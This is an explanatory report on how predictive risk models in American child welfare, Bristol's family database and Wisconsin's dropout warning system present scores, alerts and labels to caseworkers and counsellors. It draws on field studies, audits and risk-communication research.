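# Risk scores, alerts or service recommendations: what predictive models should show caseworkers

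## What does a caseworker receive when a model scores a family?

A predictive risk model uses administrative records to estimate how likely a specified outcome is for a person or family. Child-welfare, homelessness and employment agencies use such models to help decide who needs attention first. The model produces a probability, and the agency chooses whether a caseworker or supervisor sees a number, a ranked list of cases, a warning, a decision already filled in, or only the name of a service that might help. The practical dispute is whether recommending a service is safer and more useful than showing a score. Most of the field evidence comes from American child protection, where agencies have worked with these models for a decade.

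Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in 2016 for the staff who answer its child-welfare hotline. It was the first such tool in American hotline screening, according to *Recognize* (Brodsky, 2026), a policy report that argues for the technology. The tool scores each hotline report from 1 to 20 if state law allows the county to dismiss that report without an investigation.

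Three Colorado counties, Douglas, Larimer and Arapahoe, have since introduced similar tools. Douglas County, a prosperous suburb of Denver, knew of the work in Allegheny and in 2017 commissioned the Centre for Social Data Analytics, a research group at Auckland University of Technology, to explore a model of its own. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting tool, which also gives a score from 1 to 20. The county's screening staff began using it in February 2019. Douglas and Larimer are important to this subject despite their small size because both tested their tools in randomised trials.

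### From the hotline call to the services

Suppose a teacher phones a county hotline on a Monday afternoon to report that two siblings, aged five and nine, have been coming to school hungry and unwashed. The nine-year-old has mentioned that no adult was home on Saturday night. The family is invented, but the steps below are those of Allegheny and Douglas counties.

In Allegheny County, a call screener takes the report and records the incident, the alleged victims, the alleged perpetrator and anyone else in the household. The screener then checks the names against the county's data warehouse and runs the model. The county's Department of Human Services described this sequence in an April 2024 research summary. After running the model, the screener decides whether to send the report on for investigation ("screen in") or close it ("screen out"). A supervisor can change that decision. Intake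 staff make more than 80 decisions a day.

In Douglas County, a group makes the same choice for about 85% of reports. Colorado's rules require this procedure, called a RED Team (for "Read, Evaluate, Direct"). At least one supervisor and two caseworkers meet in the morning, work through questions about risk and safety for each of the previous day's reports, and look up the family's earlier contact with child welfare and the courts. The team's supervisor approves the decision. If the team wants to screen out a child under six, as it might with the five-year-old here, a second supervisor must review the case. The rest of the reports bypass the team, some because they need an immediate response.

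Once either county screens the report in, an investigator determines whether abuse or neglect took place. The agency may then close the matter, or open a case and arrange help such as child care or addiction treatment. If it wants to place the children in foster care, it has to persuade a judge.

Neither county shows investigators the score, and Allegheny also withholds it from every later caseworker. The model's output goes to the staff who decide whether to investigate, not to those who decide what help to offer. Other agencies use models during investigations. Brodsky describes a Los Angeles County tool that gives supervisors early access to case history and risk indicators during an investigation, and a statewide model in Idaho that serves both intake and the supervision of investigations.

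### From old records to a score

Developers start with old reports whose outcomes they know. For the first Allegheny model, they took nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014 and 800 pieces of information that the county's data held at screening, such as earlier referrals. They then looked for the information that best predicted what happened to the children afterwards.

Douglas County's developers compared three methods and settled on a logistic regression with a "lasso" penalty. A logistic regression gives each fact x about a family a weight b, adds up the products, and converts the total into a probability p between 0 and 1:

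z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The fitting procedure searches for the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The lasso adds a penalty that grows with the total size of the weights. This pushes many of them to exactly zero, so the finished model uses fewer facts. When the teacher's report comes in, the software retrieves the siblings' values for the remaining facts and computes p.

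Workers in these counties see a score from 1 to 20 instead of p. Developers rank a large set of past cases by p and divide them into twenty groups of equal size, with the lowest group scored 1 and the highest 20. If the siblings' p is higher than that of 83% of the past cases, they fall in the seventeenth group and score 17. The score is a rank, so a 17 does not mean a 17% chance of anything. It also does not mean twice the risk of an 8 or a 9, because the probability can rise very unevenly from one group to the next.

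A score's meaning depends on the outcome the developers choose to predict. Allegheny's first version predicted both a new referral and a removal from home. Later versions dropped the new referral because people phone hotlines for many reasons, so a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Douglas tried four outcomes and chose removal within 24 months.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says its model predicts safety problems so significant that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. This description is generous, because the training data records the removal, and the danger behind it is inferred. If caseworkers and judges have treated some kinds of family more severely than the children's safety required, the model will give such families higher scores. Douglas's developers partly addressed this concern by comparing their scores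 with a separate set of cases in which children had suffered severe, near-fatal or fatal incidents. An agency's habits can affect which of these incidents it records, but much less than they affect its decisions to remove a child.

The score is also a poor guide to how serious the current allegation is. Douglas's trainers told staff that it would reflect nothing about the current allegations and would not show whether they met the threshold for opening a case. It summarizes the family's history and what that history implies for the future. Brodsky notes that some other tools do use details from the caller, but even those models estimate a later outcome, not the seriousness of the reported incident. A family with no records can therefore score low even when a child is in real danger, while a report about a forgotten lunch can score 19 if the family has a long file.

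The score also doesn't measure whether help would work. The model learns which children the authorities removed under past practice. To find out whether child care would have kept the siblings at home, someone would have to make a separate comparison of similar families with and without it.

These limits affect how to interpret a statistic that supporters of the tools often cite. Before Allegheny adopted its tool, screeners there sent almost half of the lowest-risk cases for investigation and screened out one in four of the highest-risk ones. Vaithianathan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Douglas's old reports. In both comparisons, "risk" is the model's own estimate. Some low-scoring families will have faced allegations that plainly called for a visit, and some high-scoring families will have faced trivial ones. The figures are good evidence that screeners were not tracking the long-run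 chance of removal, but weaker evidence that they were wrong, because they also had other things to judge.

### Five forms of delivery

An agency can present a model's score to its staff in at least five ways. The table applies each one to the invented family.

| Form | What appears for the two siblings | What the worker still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "17" on a scale from 1 to 20 | What a 17 means and what to do about it |
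| Dashboard | The score beside earlier referrals and other risk factors, or the family's place in a list of cases | When to look, and which items matter |
| Alert | A message that the family has crossed a set score | Whether to respond, and how |
| Default decision | "Screen in", already selected | Whether to change it |
| Service recommendation | "Offer subsidised child care", with or without the score | Whether the service suits the family and has a place free |

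An alert or a default decision needs a threshold, the score at which the system sends the message or fills in the answer. Statisticians can estimate how many families a given threshold would flag, but choosing one is a policy decision. A lower threshold finds more of the children who are in trouble but also leads to more visits to families who are not.

Agencies mix these forms. Allegheny's screeners usually see a number, but for certain families at the two ends of the scale the county replaces it with a high-risk or low-risk label and a default decision. Service recommendations are harder to find in child protection. Brodsky lists the tools' outputs as risk scores, alerts and "structured decision-support indicators". One of the purposes she lists is to identify families who may benefit from prevention services, but this doesn't tell the worker which service, if any, would help a family.

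### Who sees it, when, and what happens if nobody acts

Besides choosing the form of the output, an agency has to decide which staff see it, when they see it, and what happens if they ignore it. Vaithianathan and colleagues' account of how Douglas County made these choices shows that much of the design depended on judgement.

The first question was whether a team should see the score before or after its discussion. About three months before launch, the researchers ran mock RED Team meetings on recent reports. Staff made a decision without the score, then saw it and discussed whether to change their minds, and finally learned what had happened to the family. They largely agreed that the score made them look beyond the allegation to the family's history, but the meetings did not settle when a real team should see it. Showing the score early could save time and might curb the tendency to look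 for evidence that fits a first impression. But staff feared that a team that saw a high score at the start would screen the report in without further thought.

During a four-week trial, the county first showed the team the score at the start, then in the later weeks withheld it until the team had reached a preliminary decision. It kept the second arrangement. The developers say the county based this choice on staff feedback, including a focus group, but they do not report comparing the decisions made under the two arrangements. The state's computer system also limits when the score is available, because it matches new reports to old records overnight. The teacher's Monday report gets its score on Tuesday, too late for anyone who has to respond urgently.

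There was considerable debate about whether investigators should see the score. Some reports would go forward because of the score even though the allegation looked innocuous. An investigator who did not know this might not understand the reason for the visit, and if it was to offer the family preventive help, could miss it. But seeing the score could interfere with the investigator's clinical judgement. The county took what it regarded as the conservative course and withheld the score. It also tried to avoid assigning an investigation to a caseworker who had sat on the RED Team for the same report. These measures protect the investigator's independence, but they do not address the risk of missing a chance to offer help, which was the best argument for showing the score.

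A score alone has no effect if the caseworker does not act on it. Staff in Douglas County could screen out a report that scored 20 or screen in one that scored 1, though the county added a check: its intake manager and an administrator share the job of reviewing high-scoring reports that the team proposes to screen out. A default decision, by contrast, stands unless somebody changes it. The effect of an alert depends on whether the agency requires anyone to respond to it.

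### Where the tools stand in late 2026

Most American child-welfare agencies still assess risk with manual tools rather than predictive models, according to *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (Administration for Children and Families, 2026). With these tools, a worker answers preset questions that carry preset weights. The Administration, part of the federal Department of Health and Human Services, considers them slow, prone to error and poor at prediction. It sees uses for predictive models well beyond the hotline, including overseeing investigations, monitoring children who remain at home, assigning staff and matching children with foster carers.

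In May 2026, the Administration for Children and Families offered funding for predictive analytics projects in child welfare. Its funding notice, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026, HHS-2026-ACF-ACYF-CA-0037), provides for ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 each, $6 million in all, over a three-year project period. Only state, territorial and tribal child-welfare agencies could apply. Each project must include a plan for monitoring the model that covers how the agency will recalibrate its weights, how it will set risk thresholds and check that they suit the jurisdiction, and what opportunities staff will have for "clinical overrides".

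ACF made the awards in August, before the planned start on 30 September. OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026) lists the recipients as Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* reports that they were chosen from 21 applications. Some recipients will use models to sort hotline calls, and others will work on foster placements, finding children permanent homes, or caseworkers' paperwork. As of early October 2026, the projects are days old, so they cannot yet add to the evidence on what caseworkers should see.

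Nebraska plans to have its own staff build a statewide platform called TRACK instead of buying one. It intends to use the platform to prioritise cases, identify opportunities for earlier intervention and allocate resources. In *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026), the Nebraska DHHS also promises to connect families with preventive help before their difficulties grow. The announcement does not state whether the platform will recommend specific services or only identify families.

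Critics of the expansion have raised objections about surveillance and bias, according to Route Fifty's report on the launch, *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026). Stapleton and colleagues heard similar objections in Allegheny in 2022, when they held seven discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and administrators. Participants thought that predictive models made the agency watch families more and help them less, and some wanted the county to give the money to families instead. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services responded that the concerns did not appear justified and that the groups had seen none of the research on racial gaps.

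Alex Adams, who heads the Administration, told StateScoop that the funded projects "focus on decision support, not decision making". That phrase could even describe a default that a supervisor may override. The federal notice mentions risk scores and flags for high-risk cases among the uses it favours but does not specify how to present them, so each of the ten agencies will have to decide what to put on the caseworker's screen.

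## How do workers read a risk number?

Douglas County RED Teams see a family's risk score, a number from 1 to 20, after they have discussed the report and reached a preliminary decision. They then have to answer a yes-or-no question, and no rule links the score to the answer. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of the meetings to study what the teams did at that point. Researchers usually judge these tools by comparing decisions or outcomes, or by asking workers afterwards what they were thinking.

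### Forty-one meetings in Douglas County

The county was running a randomised trial in which only some teams could look up the score, and it agreed to videotape meetings for the study. It taped 52 meetings, but 11 recordings did not save properly. The remaining 41 cover 207 reports, only some of which went to teams with access to the score. The researchers timed each stage of the discussion, sorted the workers' remarks into themes and tested whether decisions followed the scores.

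Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, including about three on the family's earlier contact with the authorities, four and a half on the new allegation and just under three on the first round of discussion. Most reports were ambiguous. Callers left out important details, divorcing parents accused each other, and long family histories were hard to connect to the reported incident.

Everyone on the teams had taken the three-hour training course, but it did not cover the technical details. Usually one person in the room could explain the scores. Others admitted that they had not read the training materials or did not know which records the model used. One caseworker understood a high score to mean that "there's a lot of risk factors".

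Teams discussed the score only briefly when it agreed with their decision. Someone would remark that a low score "makes sense" next to a decision to screen out, and the team would move on to the next report. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which a worker questioned a score that matched the team's view.

Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated workers. One team was unsure whether a complicated report justified an investigation and looked up the score, which was 8. A member responded, "eh?" A caseworker on another report called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. Another called such scores "useless". The frustration is understandable, because a team cannot postpone its decision or partly investigate a family, and nobody had settled whether a 12 counted for or against investigating.

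Teams talked longest when the score contradicted their own judgment. Workers often guessed the score before looking it up. In one exchange, a worker guessed 8 and learned that the score was 15. The worker asked whether the family had much history, was told it did not, and decided to "stick with 8". Teams generally looked for something wrong with the score instead of reconsidering their decision.

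Workers often explained a score by pointing to the family's history. One team screened out a report that scored 19 because the concerns about the family, including a parent's substance use, were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. In another case, a child was injured during a fight with their mother. A caseworker guessed that the score "would be a 1" without the family's earlier record, because the model had no description of the injury. Workers also suspected that the model gave too much weight to particular facts. When a report alleged that parents drank but added that they had been sober for two weeks, the team attributed the high score to the alcohol.

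They also cited things they knew but the model had no data on, such as how far to trust the caller, which parent the child slept with, and what help the family already had. Teams justified four decisions to screen out by noting that social workers were already in touch with the family or that the parents had a referral to a substance-abuse counsellor.

Some of these objections were sound. The model does leave out the current allegation, and a family with an open case may not need a second one. Other objections were guesses, because the screen did not show which facts had raised the score. Workers commonly assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise it, but the Douglas model did not use parents' criminal records. A team that discounted a high score because of an old drink-driving conviction would have been correcting for something the model had not counted. Workers also raised these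 weaknesses only when they disagreed with the score, although the model left out the current allegation in every case.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed after the team saw the score, both towards investigation. In one, a team had meant to screen out a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial information. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker went back to some cuts on the child that nobody could rule out as a sign of abuse. In the other, a team had meant to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After the team saw a score of 20, one member said they were not comfortable with the decision, and the team messaged the colleagues handling the open referral to propose combining the two.

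The researchers then fitted a logistic regression with the team's decision as the outcome and the score as the predictor. They found no significant association (slope = −0.02, standard error = 0.04, p = 0.72). A slope of that size means that one extra point on the score changes the odds of the decision by about 2%. But the estimate is so imprecise that a ten-point difference in the score could change the odds by roughly a factor of two in either direction.

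The regression is also weak evidence about whether scores influence decisions. Decisions could track scores even if nobody looked at the scores, since the model and the team both use the family's history. And a score could change a few important decisions without producing an overall correlation. The conversations are more informative, but they reveal only what people said aloud, so the transcript would not show that a high score had unsettled a worker who kept quiet about it.

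The study covers one wealthy county soon after it launched its tool. Staff knew about the cameras, and one said "this is why they're watching us", but they did not know what questions the researchers would ask. The county has since updated the model, and its teams moved to virtual meetings during the pandemic. The timing of the score probably matters too, because a team that has already committed to a decision needs a reason to reverse it. The transcripts are therefore poor evidence of what would happen if teams saw the score first.

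Within those limits, the Douglas teams showed little sign of automation bias, the habit of following an automated output when other information shows it to be wrong. They also didn't resist the tool on principle, and Eiermann and colleagues heard nobody describe it as a threat to their authority. The teams consulted the score as instructed and mostly did what they had already planned.

### What a score of 15 means

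The Douglas screen showed the team a score and, beside it, the predicted percentage of children at each score who would go into foster care or another placement outside the home within two years. When the researchers collected their data, this chance was less than 5% for children who scored below 9 and 35% for those who scored 20. The teams never discussed these percentages.

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) describe the same habit in another Colorado county, where they ran a randomised trial of a similar tool. After the team heard the full allegation, one member, usually the supervisor, looked up the score. The chance of removal appeared in the bottom-left corner of the same screen. According to Grimon and Mills, workers knew that this chance rises unevenly with the score, but the team appears to have discussed only the number from 1 to 20.

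Here are the percentages from both counties as counts of children.

| County | Score | Predicted chance of placement within two years | Of 100 such children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas | Below 9 | Under 5% | Fewer than 5 placed, more than 95 not |
| Douglas | 20 | 35% | 35 placed, 65 not |
| Grimon and Mills's trial county | 1 | Under 0.5% | Fewer than 1 placed, more than 99 not |
| Grimon and Mills's trial county | 15 | 14% | 14 placed, 86 not |
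| Grimon and Mills's trial county | 20 | 48% | 48 placed, 52 not |

In the trial county, the model predicts that 14 of 100 children with a score of 15 will enter foster care within two years. A worker could easily mistake that score for a 75% risk, because 15 is three-quarters of the way up the scale. Even among children with the highest possible score, slightly more than half are expected to stay out of care.

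A score of 15 is still high for a reported child, even though removal is unlikely. A child who scores 15 has a 14% chance of removal, at least 28 times the chance for a child who scores 1. Only about 2% of the children in the trial entered foster care during it, although it ran for less than two years.

In the trial county, the percentage rises by about 14 points between scores of 1 and 15, or roughly one point per step, and by another 34 between 15 and 20, or nearly seven per step. It therefore makes some sense for workers to pay more attention to the top of the scale than to differences in the middle. Eiermann and colleagues suggest this as one reason the teams ignored the percentages, the other being that the score was more prominent on the screen.

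But the workers were wrong to treat an 8 as neutral. Although it sits near the middle of the dial, fewer than 5 of 100 children with that score in Douglas would be placed. For an undecided team, that was fairly reassuring about the long run, even if it could not settle whether the current allegation called for a visit. The teams could have avoided this mistake by agreeing on a percentage above which they would lean towards investigating, but the researchers saw no team reason that way.

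The same score can also mean different chances in different places. A score of 20 meant a 35% chance in Douglas and a 48% chance in the trial county, which used different models built on different past cases. Vaithianathan and colleagues set the Douglas cut-offs using data from the whole greater Denver area, so a 20 marks the top 5% of the region's cases. Douglas families usually have lower predicted risk than families elsewhere in the area, so the county's staff see a higher proportion of low scores.

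The developers describe the final Douglas model as predicting removal within 24 months "if screened in". On that definition, the percentage is the chance of removal for children whom the county investigates. A team could easily misread it as the chance of harm if the county doesn't investigate, which is closer to what the team needs to know.

The developers' analysis of old Douglas reports gives a rough figure for that situation. The county had screened out over 40% of the children who would have scored 20. Of those screened out, 27% were reported again and went into care within two years. That is a lot of children, but this did not happen to the other 73%.

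### One number for several children

A hotline report often names several children, and the decision to investigate applies to the whole household. The models in Allegheny, Douglas and the trial county score each child separately, and all three counties emphasise the highest score. In Douglas, it becomes the score for the report. The trial county listed every child's score but displayed the highest most prominently. Allegheny's screeners see only the highest score, or a label that depends partly on it.

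*The Devil is in the Details*, an American Civil Liberties Union audit of the Allegheny tool, examines this choice using an invented family. The children are aged 5, 10 and 15 and score 5, 10 and 18 respectively, and the five-year-old is the alleged victim. A screener could see all three scores, only the alleged victim's 5, or only the 18. Under the county's policy at the time of the audit, the family would have received a high-risk label because at least one person scored 18 or more and at least one child was under 16.

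A screener who sees that label next to an allegation about a five-year-old may well assume that the model rated the five-year-old as high risk, when that child's score is in the lowest quarter of the scale. Any percentage attached to the highest score has the same problem, because it applies to the 15-year-old and is too high for the younger siblings. It may also be too low for the family as a whole, because the chance that at least one of three children enters care is at least as large as the chance for any one of them.

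There is also a purely statistical effect. Each score covers about 5% of the children in the developers' test data, so about 15% of children score 18 or more. Larger families have more chances to include such a child. If siblings' scores were unrelated, the share of three-child families with at least one score of 18 or more would be:

1 − 0.85³ ≈ 0.39, or 39%

If siblings always had identical scores, 15% of families would have a highest score of 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, the share would be larger. Grimon and Mills note that scores within a household are usually highly correlated, so the real share will be somewhere in between. A family whose highest score is 18 is therefore not necessarily among the riskiest 15% of families, even though the child with that score is among the riskiest 15% of children.

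The ACLU found that this upward shift affected Black families more than non-Black families. When the auditors looked at children individually, similar percentages of Black and non-Black families received every score except 1 and 20. Under the household policy, 33% of Black households would have received the high-risk label, compared with 20% of non-Black households. Family size did not explain the gap, since Black households had higher scores on average than non-Black households with the same number of children.

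The auditors also objected to how the developers reported the tool's accuracy. The developers mostly tested whether each child's score predicted that child's removal, but screeners received one result for the household. When the auditors tested the tool in ways closer to its actual use, it sometimes ranked cases less accurately and produced more false alarms and larger racial differences.

The auditors reconstructed these results by applying a 2021 version of the model to reports from 2010 to 2014, before the county had any such tool. The ACLU of Florida therefore says only that the policy "could have" created inequitable outcomes. The audit doesn't show how many families the county investigated because of a sibling's score.

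The county has a reasonable argument for looking beyond the alleged victim. Its staff had to assess every child on a report long before the tool existed, and in its own documents the county calls the labelling of particular children as victims "somewhat arbitrary". If the 15-year-old in the example were in danger, a screen showing only the five-year-old's score of 5 would hide that danger. But a list of all three scores would also let workers consider every child, and it would be less confusing than an unexplained 18.

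The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when it published the audit. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, cites an independent ethical analysis that found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. This finding supports using the model but does not settle which score a screener should see.

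### Percentages, counts and words

If workers overlook a percentage in the corner of a screen, an agency could make it larger, turn it into a count or replace it with a word. Psychologists have studied choices like these mainly in forensic mental health, where clinicians judge whether a patient is likely to become violent after leaving hospital. Like child-welfare screeners, these clinicians have to weigh a serious but uncertain harm against the downsides of intervening in somebody's life. But the studies' participants were not child-welfare workers, and most of the experiments used written cases.

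For *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) sent questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law and received 409 replies. The clinicians read summaries of patients with mental disorders, judged how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of discharge, and rated each as high, medium or low risk.

Clinicians gave lower estimates when the answer scale let them distinguish more finely between small probabilities. They also gave lower estimates when they answered in frequencies, such as a number of patients out of 100, instead of probabilities. But for any given estimate, they considered a patient more dangerous if they had expressed it as a frequency.

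*Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2003) reports a similar effect when clinicians received somebody else's estimate. Of those who read that "20 out of every 100" patients similar to the one in the case would commit an act of violence, 41% said they would refuse to discharge the patient. Of those who read the same risk as a 20% chance, only 21% said they would refuse.

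Slovic and colleagues attribute the difference to the images each wording brings to mind. In follow-up studies, a percentage made people think of one person who was unlikely to hurt anyone, while a count made them imagine the violent patients in the group. They compare this with an experiment where people could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean from a bowl. Many chose a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 over one with 1 in 10, even though they knew the odds were worse. They focused on the number of winning beans and neglected the total.

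This complicates the case for translating a score of 15 into a count. "Fourteen of 100 such children enter foster care" is easier to picture than "14%", but it may lead a worker to picture only the 14 who do. If caseworkers react as those clinicians did, a county that changed its screen to show counts could investigate more families even though the risk had not changed. Adding that the other 86 do not enter care would at least show the worker the neglected part of the comparison, though the experiments described here did not test that wording.

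The effect may also depend on the reader. In *Communicating violence risk*, Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues (2002) surveyed 226 experienced clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work. They varied whether the risk appeared as a frequency or a probability, and whether the description of the violence was vivid or bland. Only psychologists who worked in forensic facilities became more cautious about releasing a patient when given either a frequency or a vivid description. It's hard to say which group a hotline screener would resemble. Screeners read about injured children every day, which may make frightening images easier to recall, but the psychologists were deciding about patients already in hospital.

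A related finding from health research has not held up very well. Earlier experiments suggested that people find a risk of "1 in 12" more worrying than "10 in 120", and some researchers recommended that doctors avoid the first form. *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* (2014) describes five large replications, three of which found no statistically significant effect. These replications didn't compare percentages with counts, so they don't overturn the results with forensic clinicians. Still, they give agencies a reason to test a new format on their own staff before adopting it because of a single striking experiment.

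Leaving out the numbers can also mislead people. In the University of Oregon's *When doctors skip the numbers, patients may misjudge health risks*, researchers and clinicians say that patients often overestimate a risk described only in words, and they encourage doctors to include numbers. Caseworkers have more experience with risk than most patients do, but "high risk" gives them even less information than a score of 18. A worker could reasonably take it to mean that removal is more likely than not, but the ACLU notes that in Allegheny, fewer than half of the children with the highest possible score are removed.

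Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* summarises a 2019 journal article about how jurors perceive a defendant's risk of future violence. It recommends that expert witnesses present the risk in several formats, along with a comprehensive plan for managing it, so that jurors do not overestimate the danger. Jurors are lay people who hear one case and have an expert to explain the figures, whereas a RED Team goes through about five reports in a meeting, usually with one colleague who understands the score. Still, the advice offers an alternative to choosing between a visible score and a service recommendation, which is to show the probability together with what could be done to reduce it.

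## What happens when scores arrive as dashboards and alerts?

Douglas County's RED Teams look up a score because every meeting has to end in a decision. Many agencies instead put predictions on a dashboard, which staff can leave unopened for weeks. When they do look, they may have no decision to make that day. Alerts reach workers without their having to check a screen, but most alerts about rare events are false.

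### Bristol's Think Family Database

Bristol, a city in south-west England, has had a tool of this kind, the Think Family Database, since 2016, according to The Bristol Cable (2026). It reportedly holds records on about 475,000 current and former residents. It combines information on housing, education, crime and policing so that frontline workers can see more of a family's situation than any single agency's records show.

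A slide presentation by Cooke (2020), a business intelligence developer, lists the database's indicators, which include school attendance below 90%, three fixed-term exclusions, rent arrears, domestic violence and concerns about mental health. A worker can check each indicator against the original record. The worker can also get an idea of whom to phone from rent arrears, but not from a score of 15.

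Bristol builds scores from the same material. IICSA, the public inquiry into child sexual abuse in England and Wales, describes a model that uses 35 datasets to estimate which children are at risk of sexual exploitation. According to Bristol City Council, software first adds up known risk factors in police data, such as episodes of going missing. A predictive model then learns from the records of children whom key workers have identified as exploited, and looks for others with similar records. Like a model trained on past removals, this model can repeat past mistakes. If key workers have tended to miss exploited boys, the model will tend to miss them too. The combined score goes to the council's safeguarding staff and to the police team that deals with exploitation. The council says that a trained professional always makes the decision.

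Research on how Bristol's frontline staff use the database is hard to find. A description of what goes into a dashboard does not show how often workers open it or what they do differently afterward. The best evidence on whether such a list helps the people named on it comes from schools.

### Wisconsin's coloured lists

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran a Dropout Early Warning System for the state's middle schools from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The system estimated each student's chance of graduating from high school on time. Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) explains that schools received a list with a colour beside each name: green for low risk, yellow for moderate and red for high.

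*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using nearly a decade of data. The researchers came from universities and institutes outside the department, which supplied the data and the models. The system used more than 40 pieces of information for each student, including test scores, family income, race and school-wide statistics. Staff could see the results on a state website but did not have to look, and about two-thirds of districts logged on at least once a year. The main users were high-school counsellors, who had to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first.

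The department assigned colours by comparing each student's predicted probability with a cut-off of 0.785, allowing a margin of error, usually about 0.03, on either side of the prediction. A student was red if the whole range fell below the cut-off, green if the whole range was above it, and yellow if the range included the cut-off.

| Label | Usual predicted chance of graduating on time | Share of students | Actually graduated on time |
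|---|---|---|---|
| Red (high risk) | Below about 0.755 | About 11% | Just under 70% |
| Yellow (moderate risk) | About 0.755 to 0.815 | About 6% | 83% |
| Green (low risk) | Above about 0.815 | About 83% | Nearly 97% |

The labels clearly separated students by risk. Perdomo and colleagues put the area under the curve (AUC) at 0.80, which is the probability that a randomly chosen student who graduated on time had a better prediction than a randomly chosen student who did not. But the red label's positive predictive value, the share of red students who did not graduate on time, was only a little over 30%. Some of the others may have graduated because a school noticed the label and helped them, rather than because the model was wrong.

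The probabilities underneath the colours were much less reliable. They understated students' real chances of graduating, and did so more for White students than for non-White students. Among students with an actual graduation rate of 80%, predictions were around 0.35 for White students and around 0.6 for non-White students. A counsellor who started with the lowest predictions would reach those White students first, although both groups needed help equally. A dashboard that displayed these probabilities would have given staff a less accurate picture than the colours alone.

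Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether a red label improved a student's chance of graduating. Comparing all red students with all yellow ones would not answer this, because red students faced more difficulties to begin with. The researchers instead used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. If the upper ends of two students' ranges are 0.784 and 0.786, the students are practically identical as far as the model can tell, but one is red and the other yellow. Any sudden jump in graduation at the cut-off is therefore probably due to the label. The researchers estimated it with a regression that amounts to:

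Y = α + τD + β(u − 0.785) + γD(u − 0.785)

Here Y is 1 if the student graduated on time and 0 otherwise, u is the upper end of the student's range, and D is 1 for a red label and 0 for a yellow one. The terms with β and γ allow graduation to rise with the prediction at a different rate on each side of the cut-off, so τ is the size of the jump there.

Among 1,888 students very close to the cutoff, in districts that used the website, a red label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). For yellow compared with green, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). An improvement of 5 points would be considerable, roughly the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect, or even slight harm.

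The result compares red students with yellow students in places where staff could see everyone's colour, so it cannot show whether students would have done worse without the dashboard. It also applies only to students near the line between the two colours, and a counsellor's attention may help students far below that line either more or less.

Two randomised trials of other early-warning systems, which Perdomo and colleagues summarise, come closer to testing a complete system. The first involved 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states. After a year, the schools assigned to introduce a warning system, about half of the total, had slightly less chronic absence than the others but no improvement in suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to follow most students to graduation, and schools in the larger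 one had considerable trouble implementing the system.

One likely reason for the weak results is that labelling a student as at risk does not provide help, such as a tutor. The Wisconsin department recommended that schools act at once on students labelled red, and it offered training and online resources. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that schools had no prescriptive guidance on how to respond to the predictions, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did. Counsellors knew which students to consider first, but they had to decide for themselves how to help, within what the school could afford.

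Perdomo and colleagues go further and doubt that Wisconsin needed predictions about individual students at all. They trained two new models, one on all the data in the system and one only on facts about schools and districts, such as cohort size, average test scores and local income. From about 40,000 students, each model selected the 11% it rated riskiest. Of the students selected by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those selected by the school-level model. If an extra service raised any such student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, it would produce the same number of additional graduates in either group.

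Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that school-level prediction offers "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". A state can give a school smaller classes or a better building, which a school cannot give to a single student. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts, so a state official has little need for a student-by-student dashboard to decide where to start.

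The argument depends on the assumption that a service helps a student with a 61% chance as much as one with a 68% chance. That is plausible but untested, and Perdomo and colleagues had no data on particular services. School-level targeting also overlooks struggling students in successful schools. The researchers caution against applying the lesson in places that may be very different from Wisconsin socially and geographically, such as New York City. A child-welfare agency has a further reason for caution, because a hotline screener must decide about one household and cannot investigate a neighbourhood.

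### Do explanations repair a bare score?

The Douglas teams' screen didn't show what had raised a family's score, so they often guessed, sometimes wrongly. Listing the reasons seems an obvious remedy, and *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to do this with child-welfare staff in Larimer County, Colorado. One of the researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan, had led development of the county's risk model.

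In December 2019, the team first observed how staff made screening decisions without a model. Later, 19 social workers and supervisors, in three groups, discussed old reports along with a score. They had difficulties similar to those in Douglas, and one group said it didn't understand the score well enough to use it properly.

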